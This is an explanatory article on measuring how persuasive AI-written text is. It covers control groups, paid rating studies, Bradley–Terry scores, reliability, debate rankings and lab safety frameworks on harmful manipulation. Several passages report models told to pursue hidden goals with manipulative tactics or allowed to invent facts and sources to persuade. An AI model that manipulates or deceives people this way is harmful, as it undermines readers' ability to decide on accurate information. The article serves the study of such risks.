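# Measuring how persuasive AI-written text is, with paid ratings and advertising data

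## What a measure of persuasiveness has to specify

Persuasiveness is the effect that a text or conversation has on what people believe, intend or do, compared with a stated alternative. Charities, advertisers, election campaigns and health agencies have long wanted to know how persuasive their messages are. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, make the question more pressing because they can quickly write a hundred variants of a message, and someone has to decide which ones work.

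Some researchers pay people to judge how convincing texts are. Others run experiments in which participants state an opinion before and after reading a message, or decide whether to give up some money. Advertisers mostly count clicks and purchases. People call a text "persuasive" if it does well on any of these measures, although it can do well on one and badly on another.

### Persuasion and manipulation

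In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as any change that someone or something causes in a person's beliefs or behaviour. They define persuasion as influence that works through the person's own thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion openly appeals to reason, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs.

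Some authors reserve the word "persuasion" for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen use it for both rational and non-rational kinds, partly because a person or model told to change someone's mind is likely to mix the two, and partly because there may be no sharp line between them. For example, a charity that reports true figures, but only from its best year, is hard to classify.

Measuring how far a text changes readers' opinions does not establish whether it informed or manipulated them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision with a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad decision. Both could move a reader ten points on an opinion scale. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind therefore counted how often a model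 used manipulative tactics and separately measured how far its conversation partners changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change.

Defining persuasiveness by a text's effect on readers also lets researchers measure it without deciding whether the writer intended to persuade. Many older definitions require that intention, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions.

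### The quantity to estimate

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines influence by a comparison: an AI system convinces someone to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. For one person, then, the effect of a text is the outcome after reading it minus the outcome that the same person would have had under the alternative. Averaged over an audience of $N$ people, this is

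$$
\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_i(\text{text}) - Y_i(\text{alternative})\,\right]
$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$ after some stated delay.

Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign some people to read the text and others, the control group, to get the alternative. The groups then differ in age, politics and generosity only by chance, so the control group's average can stand in for what the readers would have thought or done without the text. The difference between the two averages estimates $\tau$. This method is called a randomised controlled trial, though advertisers usually call it an A/B test when it compares two versions of something. Without random assignment, the comparison can mislead badly because, for example, people who open a charity's email probably liked the charity more to begin with.

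The formula leaves four things open, and the answer depends on each of them: the outcome, the alternative, the audience and the delay.

The measured effect of a text depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a language model writes an appeal for a charity that repairs village wells. After reading it, people rate their agreement that the charity deserves support at 56 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 50 among people who read nothing, 53 among those who read a neutral description of the charity, and 57 among those who read a human fundraiser's appeal. The effect of the model's text is therefore +6, +3 or −1, and all three figures are correct. A charity deciding whether to send anything needs the comparison with no message, while one considering replacing its copywriter needs the comparison with the human appeal. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that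 language models will add little because they do not improve on the best human messages, which a trial with only a no-message control group cannot test.

In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read static information cards that also favoured one side. The estimates therefore measure how much a conversation with the model adds to the effect of reading one-sided material. Comparing against a group that received no information would probably have given larger estimates.

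The audience matters because people start with different opinions. Someone who already rates the charity at 100 cannot go higher, and an average change of zero can hide one group that moved up and another that moved down. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Results differed significantly between countries and between topics, and the model was least effective on health.

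A measure also has to specify how long after reading the outcome is measured. Most experiments measure it within minutes, which is convenient but provides little evidence about the effect a month later. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which emotional conversations with an AI system improved mood immediately but had no long-term psychosocial benefit. Although mood differs from opinion, a change in opinion can fade in the same way.

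### Six outcomes, and two versions of one appeal

Suppose the model writes two versions of the appeal for wells. The story version is about one girl who walks two hours a day for water. The figures version gives the cost of a repair, the number of people who use each well and the findings of an outside audit. The table lists six possible outcomes for both versions, from the easiest to collect to the hardest. All the numbers are invented.

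| Outcome | Measurement | Story version | Figures version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged convincingness | Share of raters who pick it as the more convincing | 42% | 58% |
| Stated attitude | Average agreement that the charity deserves support, 0 to 100 | 56 | 54 |
| Action inside a study | Average gift out of a £1 bonus | 29p | 29p |
| Click | Clicks from 100,000 impressions | 1,200 | 800 |
| Conversion | Monthly donations begun, from the same impressions | 24 | 28 |
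| Lasting behaviour | Donors still giving after a year | 14 | 9 |

Judged convincingness comes from people paid to rate texts, usually through a crowdsourcing site. When asked to choose between texts, raters may look for evidence, and the version with figures has more of it. Unlike the other outcomes, this one doesn't require anyone to change. A rater who already gives to the charity, or who never would, can still judge the text. The rating is an opinion about the text, and whether it also predicts the text's effect needs to be tested.

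To measure stated attitude, the researcher pays participants to read one version of the text, or nothing, and then answer a question about their own position. Here sympathy for the girl may count for more than the audit, since agreeing that a charity deserves support costs no money. Once participants can give away some of a £1 bonus, supporting the charity does cost them money, and in the example the story is no longer more persuasive than the audit. Akbulut and colleagues included a similar step in their studies. After stating a final position, participants faced one task that asked for a commitment in principle and one that involved money.

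The remaining outcomes come from outside the laboratory, where the charity runs both versions as advertisements. An impression is one display of an advertisement to one person, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, here 1.2% for the story version and 0.8% for the figures version. Many people may click on the story only to find out what happened to the girl. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants, in this case a monthly donation, and the conversion rate is conversions divided by clicks, here 2% for the story version and 3.5% for the figures version. Some of these donors would have given without any advertisement, so careful advertisers try to count incremental conversions, the ones the advertisement caused. A year later the story version is ahead again, perhaps because donors who came for the figures have switched to a charity with better figures.

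These explanations are guesses, and another charity might see the opposite pattern. The rows of the table don't contradict each other, because each uses a different $Y$. A charity that needs steady income should care most about the last row. It will still be tempted to decide on an earlier one, because the two versions' 200,000 impressions produced 2,000 clicks but only 52 donations, and the last row takes a year to measure.

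### The persuasiveness of a model

Comparing how persuasive two language models are takes more than comparing one text from each, because a model can write on any topic, its text depends on the prompt, and it produces a different text each time it runs. A model's persuasiveness is therefore an average of $\tau$ over topics, prompts and samples, and whoever measures it has to choose the topics and prompts.

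This adds an error that more participants cannot remove. If a model's texts vary in effect with a standard deviation of 3 points and a study tests ten of them, the choice of texts alone leaves a standard error of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95 points, in the estimate for the model, even if a million people read each text. A study with many readers and few texts can therefore measure the effects of those texts very precisely without giving a precise estimate for the model.

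The prompt can matter as much as the topic. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with two sets of instructions, both of which gave it a hidden goal. One told it to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue that goal, and the other instead told it not to deceive the participant. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares fifteen models on nine automated tests of persuasion. Each score is an average over items, such as 100 different claims. Seven of the models came first on at least one test. The tests disagreed partly because some models refuse some of the tasks, so a score reflects both willingness and ability to persuade.

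### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If it is high, repeating the measurement gives similar results. One common check is to split the data at random into halves, for instance by dividing a panel of raters in two, score every text once from each half, and see whether the two sets of scores agree. Dementaviciute and colleagues count a test as reliable if its split-half reliability is at least 0.80.

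The donation counts in the table would do poorly on such a check, because chance alone produces differences of about seven between counts as small as 24 and 28. The figures version's lead of four is therefore no evidence that it brings in more donors.

Low reliability also makes two measures look less related than they are. If measures $a$ and $b$ have reliabilities $r_a$ and $r_b$, then

$$
\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_a\, r_b}
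$$

Two measures of the same thing would correlate at only 0.63 if their reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, because 0.63 is the square root of the product of those reliabilities. A weak correlation between ratings and clicks could mean that they measure different things, or just that one of them is noisy. Dividing the observed correlation by that square root estimates what the correlation would be without the noise. Dementaviciute and colleagues compare the corrected value with 0.7, a common yardstick for whether two measures capture the same thing.

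Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity. If all raters prefer longer texts, they will agree closely, and their scores will be a reliable measure of length. Validity also depends on how the measure is used. Clicks may be a good measure of interest in the girl's story but a poor measure of income for the charity. Experiments can have validity problems too. King cautions that behaviour in DeepMind's controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

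### Who needs these measures

Advertisers need measures of persuasiveness to choose between texts, and models write more and more of those texts. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, points out that Google uses its Gemini models to write advertising copy in AI Max and also checks them for dangerous capabilities, including manipulation. An advertiser hopes these models have a large effect on readers, while a safety team hopes they don't. The two will usually also measure different outcomes, compare the text with different alternatives and test it on different audiences.

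The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the Act, includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Akbulut and colleagues observe that both documents define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Because an experiment cannot ethically cause its participants significant harm, the researchers measured smaller changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy.

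Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its safety framework in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that would reasonably result in additional severe harm. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so Google states the alternative it is comparing against. It does not quantify "substantially", and it calls the threshold exploratory. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. According to the report's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching thresholds concerning cyberattacks,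 biological risks and stealth, but the summary does not list manipulation among them.

OpenAI has moved the other way, at least in its best-known document, the Preparedness Framework. The first version included persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it and left persuasion to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm, a reason that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way, but on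 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI has meanwhile brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the EU Code and a Californian law. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, for which OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. Monitoring can find a campaign that is already under way, but it has no control group, so it cannot by itself show how many people's minds the campaign changed.

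## Convincingness ratings by paid raters

Convincingness ratings are cheap to collect. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) paid $5,520 for about 85,000 judgements of which of two arguments was more convincing, or roughly six and a half cents each. A rating study doesn't measure whether raters change their minds, so it needs no control group. Researchers recruit raters, ask them about one or two texts, discard careless answers and combine the rest into a score. Choices at each step can change which text scores higher.

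### Raters and questions

Most researchers recruit on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where they can select people by country, education or the share of past work that clients accepted. Habernal and Gurevych recruited about 3,900 Americans with an acceptance rate of at least 96%. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, wanted people trained to analyse texts, so they required a degree in the arts or humanities. All the ratings they kept came from just 18 people. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected three comparisons from each of 3,234 people in the UK, or 9,702 in total. A small trained panel will probably answer more consistently than a large one, but its ratings reflect public opinion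 less closely.

Studies of persuasiveness ask raters different questions. Habernal and Gurevych asked which argument was more convincing and told raters to be objective and not to judge whether the claim was true. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM (2019) asked raters whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Robinson and colleagues asked which debater "presented the more persuasive arguments". Pauli and colleagues asked which text used more persuasive language, and told raters in their guide that it didn't matter whether the text had persuaded them. Their data are ratings of style, because they treat persuasive language as a style that can carry sound or unsound reasoning and distinguish it from convincingness, which they tie to evidence and logic.

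None of these studies asked "Did this convince you?" A rater who only gives to charities with audited accounts may still expect the story about the girl and the well to work on other people. If the question doesn't specify who the text should convince, some raters will answer for themselves and others for an imagined public, and the average will mix the two. IBM's wording partly avoids this by naming a use for the argument, although an argument that suits a speech may not suit a leaflet. No study asked the same raters both whether a text convinced them and whether it would convince others, so the size of the difference is unknown. A researcher can ask both questions or name the audience, such as people who have never given to the charity.

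### One text or two

In the simplest design, each rater gives one text a number, say from 1 to 5. But one rater's 4 may be another's 2, so if generous raters see more of one writer's texts, that writer gains an advantage. Researchers can reduce the problem by having every rater score texts from every writer, then subtracting each rater's average from their scores. Gretz and colleagues avoided the scale by asking ten raters per argument for a yes or no, then computed a score between 0 and 1 from the answers.

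Showing two texts side by side also removes the need for a shared scale. Habernal and Gurevych chose this design because they thought a single convincingness score would depend too much on the reader's beliefs and background. The drawback is that $n$ texts make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A charity with 100 versions of its appeal would need 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair, but only 100 ratings to score each version once. In practice, it can compare a sample of the pairs and estimate the rest with a model.

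IBM tried both designs. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) introduced about 6,300 individually scored arguments and 14,000 pairs, and Gretz and colleagues followed it with 30,497 scored arguments on 71 topics. To check the individual scores, they showed raters pairs of arguments on the same side of a topic. Raters preferred the higher-scoring argument 90% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.5 but at most 0.75. That fell to 66% when the scores differed by 0.25 or less, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are inflated because the researchers had dropped pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agreed. Individual scores can separate a strong argument from a poor one, but a charity choosing between two finished drafts would do better to have raters compare them directly.

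Side-by-side comparison reduces validity in one respect, because it draws attention to differences that a person who sees only one text would never notice. A rater who sees both appeals can tell that the story version doesn't mention an audit, whereas a donor who scrolls past the story alone has no reminder that an audit might exist.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each text a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

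$$
P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_B - s_A)}
$$

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of winning. The difference $s_A - s_B$ is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 70 to 30 for A over B, so $s_A - s_B = \ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$, and 60 to 40 for B over C, so $s_B - s_C = \ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. Adding the two gives $s_A - s_C \approx 1.25$, and the formula predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, although no rater has compared them. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since $7/3 \times 3/2 = 3.5$, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are about 78%.

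With only 100 comparisons per pair, this prediction is rough. The standard error of each log-odds is √(1/wins + 1/losses), which gives 0.22 and 0.20 here. Combining them gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 86% for the prediction, if the comparisons are independent. With more texts, a computer finds the scores that make all the observed choices most likely.

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the results. An appeal can therefore rank first out of ten even if all ten are unconvincing. Including the same familiar text in every study, such as last year's appeal, gives the scores a reference point.

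The model also assumes consistent preferences. If raters prefer A to B for its story, B to C for its figures and C to A for its brevity, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Habernal and Gurevych tested for such cycles, with an average of 529 pairs per topic. After they removed unreliable pairs and ties, about 400 remained, and they had to discard only 35 of these to remove every cycle. When they kept the ties, they had to discard 132 of about 503. Raters seem to be more consistent about which argument is better than about which arguments are equally good. Robinson and colleagues allowed ties and counted each as half a win for each side, while Pauli and colleagues required raters to choose one.

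Habernal and Gurevych kept 11,650 of their original 16,927 pairs in the strict version of their dataset. They removed ties and contradictions, so the remaining pairs make raters look more consistent than they were. Researchers still use these pairs, for example in *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text that also builds on IBM's pairs.

### Careless raters and the final score

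Some raters click at random to finish quickly, and researchers can catch them with questions that have a right answer. Gretz and colleagues put a hidden test before one in five arguments, asking which side the argument supported, and removed raters who got more than 20% of these wrong, typically 5 to 10% of all raters. Breum and colleagues, in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), included obviously weak or invalid arguments in an extra 10% of their pairs and removed raters who failed more than a quarter of these checks. Habernal and Gurevych required raters to write a reason for every choice, then read the reasons and rejected 1,161 answers for copying, nonsense or arguing the rater's own case.

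Rejecting raters who disagree with the others catches random clicking, but it also removes attentive people with unusual taste. The remaining raters will therefore agree more, whether or not their ratings have improved. A hidden question about which side an argument takes is safer, because raters can pass it whatever they think of the argument's quality.

To combine the remaining answers, one can take a simple average or give some raters more weight. Gretz and colleagues measured each rater's reliability as their average agreement with others who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments. An argument's score is then the reliability of the raters who said yes, added up, divided by the total reliability of everyone who judged it:

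$$
\text{score}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} r_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{yes or no}} r_j}
$$

If three raters with a reliability of 0.1 say yes and one with 0.2 says no, the simple average is 0.75 and the weighted average is 0.6. Gretz and colleagues compared the weighted average with MACE, a statistical program that estimates each rater's competence and the most probable answer together. From the same answers, the two methods gave different winners in around 20% of argument pairs. When new raters judged a sample of those pairs, they agreed with MACE in only 55% of cases. The researchers still tended to prefer the weighted average because they wanted a gradual scale, and MACE pushes most scores towards 0 or 1.

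Habernal and Gurevych first used MACE to decide which argument won each pair, then ranked the arguments. Simpson and Gurevych, in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), object that errors in the first step carry over into the ranking, and that the first step needs several paid judgements per pair. Fitting one model directly to all the individual choices avoids both problems, so a researcher with a fixed budget can buy one judgement on each of many pairs.

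### How far raters agree

The usual statistics for agreement, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, are 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They are often low for ratings of convincingness. In the IBM data, the average kappa on argument quality was 0.12, and among the raters of the UK debates, alpha was 0.188.

The raters behind the IBM figure also had to say, in the same task, which side each argument supported, and their kappa on that question was 0.83. Carelessness therefore cannot explain the IBM figure. The raters were reading the arguments but had different views of what makes one good.

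Averaging over many raters can still give a reliable score. Gretz and colleagues split the ten answers for each argument into two sets of five, and the two resulting scores correlated at 0.42. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, estimates the reliability of $k$ raters from the reliability $r_1$ of one:

$$
r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}
$$

A correlation of 0.42 for five raters implies about 0.13 for one and 0.59 for ten. Reaching the 0.80 that Dementaviciute and colleagues require would take about 28 raters per argument, nearly three times as many as IBM paid for. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because the researchers knew less about each rater's reliability after the split.

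Robinson and colleagues had only seven raters for each pair of excerpts, but every debater appeared in 126 pairs, so each debater received 882 judgements. They interpret the disagreement between raters as a sign that persuasiveness is subjective rather than as noise. A low alpha fits either explanation, because raters would disagree whether they had firm but different tastes or answered at random. Showing some raters the same pair twice, a week apart, would distinguish between these explanations.

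### Persuasive-Pairs

Pauli and colleagues reached a much higher alpha, 0.61, with a dataset called Persuasive-Pairs. They took texts of 75 to 300 characters from clickbait headlines, an online debating forum, conversations about giving to charity, American presidential debates and news articles containing propaganda techniques. A language model then rewrote each text to sound either more or less persuasive at about the same length. GPT-4 wrote half of the rewrites, LLaMA 3 a third and Mixtral the rest. This produced 2,697 pairs of an original and its rewrite.

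Three raters judged every pair. They chose the text with more persuasive language and marked the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which gives a score from −3 to 3 with no zero. The work came in batches of about 90 pairs, with four practice examples, two attention checks and five questions on which raters had agreed in a pilot. The researchers rejected a batch if the rater made more than one mistake on the checks or had a kappa of 0.2 or less with the other raters. They had to redo 15.9% of the ratings.

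The design helps to explain the high agreement. In half the pairs, a model had removed persuasive language from one text, and the screening removed raters who disagreed. The raters' guide also listed emotional appeals, loaded language, name labelling and exaggeration as signs of persuasive language, and the instructions to the rewriting models named the same techniques. To some extent, the raters were recognising techniques from a list that the models had also received, which is easier than judging what would persuade somebody.

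The raters' majority choice matched the instruction well when the model had to make a text less persuasive. It matched less well when the model had to make one more persuasive, and for the forum comments there was no agreement beyond chance. The original texts came from sources selected for their persuasive content, which may have made them easier to weaken than to strengthen.

The models also tended to write shorter texts when asked for less persuasion and slightly longer ones when asked for more. The difference in length had a rank correlation of 0.388 with the raters' scores, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation in the ranks. Raters may have rewarded length itself, but cutting loaded adjectives also shortens a text, so the cause is unclear. When Pauli and colleagues let GPT-4 write without a length limit, its "more persuasive" rewrites scored higher, according to a model they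 had trained on the ratings.

### OpenAI's test on ChangeMyView

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), published when the company still tracked persuasion as a risk category, reported a test based on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. People there post an opinion with their reasons, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and gathered 3,000 ratings from people who graded the replies from 1 to 5.

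OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. It was about 80 to 90% for o1 and three other models, and OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gives the same range for a later model. OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance at 95% and concluded that its models wrote arguments "similarly persuasive" to human ones, which understates a result of about 80% or higher.

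The percentile also depends on how OpenAI counts ties, which it doesn't explain. Ties are common on a five-point scale. For example, a hypothetical model whose replies win 60% of comparisons, tie 30% and lose 10% would be at the 60th percentile if ties count as losses and the 75th if they count as half a win. The choice of human replies matters at least as much, because a model that beats the average successful commenter may still lose to the best ones.

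OpenAI's raters were also third parties judging replies addressed to someone else, whereas a delta records that a particular person reported a change of mind. OpenAI could easily have tested the ratings' validity by checking whether raters gave higher grades to human replies that had earned a delta than to those that hadn't, but neither system card reports such a comparison.

OpenAI ran a second test in which raters saw two short political messages, as if on social media, and chose the more persuasive one. In the first system card, o1 without its safety restrictions won 47.1% of comparisons against GPT-4o. In the second, o1 won 53.3%. Both cards compare o1 with the latest GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o version may have changed between them. Neither card gives a margin of error, and these figures don't show which model writes more persuasive messages.

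### Judged persuasiveness and formal debate

Robinson and colleagues tested whether debaters who sound persuasive also argue well. They staged 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems, built by running GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in three ways. Each model competed alone, as a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and as a team that could also retrieve examples from a database of earlier arguments.

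Raters saw four-turn excerpts from two different debates and compared "Speaker A" in one with "Speaker A" in the other. Both speakers argued from the same side of politics. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a ranking of all 22 debaters, and the nine language-model versions took the top nine places.

A second ranking came from the outcomes of the debates. Under the formal rules, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Robinson and colleagues call this logical persuasiveness and report that the models dropped substantially on it. The published rankings show a more uneven picture:

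| Debater | Rank by raters | Rank by debate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, team with retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3 alone | 9 | 12 |
| Average of the nine models | 5 | 8 |
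| Average of the 13 students | 16 | 13.9 |

The raters' two favourites each fell twelve places, and a student whom the raters had ranked fifteenth came first. But three of the nine models rose, and most did not fall sharply. On average the models still ranked above the students, though they lost much of their lead.

The second ranking may also be a poor measure of logic, because a debater with bad arguments can avoid losing by never conceding. Each language model decided for itself whether it had conceded, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may give in too readily. The software also had to identify concessions by classifying each sentence as a type of move, and even the best classifier scored only about 0.6 out of 1 at this. Mistral Medium never debated a human, which weakens its strong result. The study shows that raters' choices and debate outcomes can differ for the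 same debater, but it can't show that raters prefer bad logic. A better test would be to have a panel of logicians check the arguments for errors without knowing who wrote them.

The human baseline was weak too. The 13 students were not trained persuaders, and some said they were unsure what left-wing and right-wing positions were. Outscoring them is a much smaller achievement than outscoring professional speechwriters.

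### Other influences on a rating

Raters may favour arguments for positions they already hold. Habernal and Gurevych therefore only paired arguments on the same side of a topic, so that a supporter of school uniforms could not simply vote for uniforms. In their study, 66% of raters reported no view on the topic, 20% agreed with the side they were judging and 14% disagreed, so the researchers concluded that there should be no systematic bias. Beliefs can still affect ratings when arguments are paired this way, since a believer comparing two arguments for Christianity may prefer the one that quotes scripture. Computing separate scores for raters who agree and disagree with the side would show how large this effect is.

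Robinson and colleagues computed separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters. All three were close to the overall ranking, with alphas of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because the overall ranking includes each group's own answers, and left-leaning raters gave about half of all answers. Comparing the groups' rankings with each other would avoid this.

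Researchers can control length by setting limits. Habernal and Gurevych used arguments of 10 to 110 words, and IBM allowed 35 to 210 characters. If lengths still differ, the analyst can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model so that the log-odds become $s_A - s_B + \beta(\ell_A - \ell_B)$, where $\ell$ is a text's length in words and $\beta$ is the advantage per extra word. The scores then compare texts as if they were equally long. This overcorrects if the longer text persuades because it contains more evidence.

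Fluency is harder to separate from quality. One argument in the IBM data, "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education", scored 0.05 out of 1. The grammar is poor, but the argument also does little more than repeat the motion, so it is unclear which problem led to the low score. Correcting the grammar of every text before rating would help separate the two. Whether to do so depends on the purpose of the ratings, because readers of an advertisement see the text with its errors, and clumsy writing may reduce donations to the charity.

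Raters who know that an AI wrote a text might mark it down, or trust it more because they expect a computer to get the facts right. The simplest remedy is to hide the author. Robinson and colleagues showed raters only "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", and their published instructions don't mention language models. Raters may still recognise a chatbot's style, so it is worth asking them afterwards who they think wrote each text. To measure the effect of knowing the author, a study would have to randomly label the same text as human or AI, and none of these studies did.

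The people who rate texts often differ from the people who will read them. White raters completed 97.8% of the batches in Persuasive-Pairs, and women completed two thirds. One person rated 24 of the roughly 30 batches, so about four fifths of the pairs include that person's opinion. The raters in the UK study all had some higher education, and only 58 of them were over 70, an age group that matters a great deal to many charities. The over-70s' ranking agreed less well with the overall one, at 0.78, but they made only 174 judgements, so this may be chance. Weighting answers to match the population corrects for known differences such as age if each group has enough raters, but a charity would do better to recruit raters from its own mailing list.

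Raters can now paste both texts into a chatbot and submit its choice. Most of the checks above would not catch this, since a chatbot can pass an attention check, spot a planted weak argument and write a plausible reason. Agreement between raters might even improve, because many would be submitting choices from the same few models. If those models tend to choose AI-written text, comparisons between human and AI writers will also be biased. Neither Pauli and colleagues nor Robinson and colleagues estimate how many of their raters did this.

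Researchers can block copying and pasting, record how long each answer takes, and have a smaller group rate the same texts under supervision. The raters for Persuasive-Pairs took an average of 36.6 minutes per batch, or about 23 seconds a pair, which is believable for two short texts. That average could still include a few very quick batches, so researchers should publish each rater's times.

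## Experiments that measure changed attitudes and behaviour

In a persuasion experiment, participants report their own position on an issue, and the researcher infers persuasion by comparing the answers of people who read different things. Unlike raters, participants don't need to know what persuades them or other people. However, these experiments need many participants, because opinions vary between people far more than a single text is likely to change them.

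### The control group

Suppose average support for the wells charity rises from 40 to 50 among people who read its appeal. The appeal may not deserve credit for all ten points. Some people think about the question between the two ratings, and others correct a careless first answer. If support rises from 40 to 43 in a control group that reads an unrelated text, the effect of the appeal is

$$
(50-40)-(43-40) = 7 \text{ points.}
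$$

The drift can be larger when researchers select people for their views. People who rate the charity at 10 today include some who would normally rate it at 20, so the group's average rating will probably rise next time, whatever they read.

With random assignment, a researcher could skip the first rating and compare only the final ones. But the first rating accounts for much of the difference between individuals, so adjusting for it makes the estimated effect more precise. If the two ratings correlate at $\rho$, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.8 this factor is 0.36, so 360 participants give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without a first rating. However, the first question reveals the topic of the study, and people may stick to an answer they have just given.

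### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read a roughly 250-word argument for it, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims covered both sides of 28 topics, such as the regulation of AI companions, on which Anthropic expected few people to have firm views. Three people wrote arguments for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote the other arguments. Anthropic used four prompts, with instructions to make a compelling case that would win over sceptics, to act as an expert persuasive writer, to use logical reasoning, or to write an argument that could include invented facts and sources.

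Within each size class, newer models changed readers' ratings more than older ones. Human-written arguments had the largest average effect, but it was not statistically significantly different from that of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model. The prompt that allowed models to make things up changed ratings the most overall. Most readers either kept their first rating or raised it by one point.

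Claude 3 Opus and the human writers may differ in persuasiveness more than their similar scores suggest. Only three people read each argument, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Each model's score also averages over all four prompts, whereas someone trying to persuade would use the best one.

For its control condition, Anthropic had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Readers' ratings hardly changed, so they evidently weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. But people are certain about the freezing point of water and unsure about AI companions, so their opinions on AI companions could drift much more without any argument. A better control group would have rated the same claims twice and read something irrelevant in between. The ranking of the models is probably still right, because any drift would affect all of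 them equally, but the size of their effects remains uncertain.

### A quiz with money at stake

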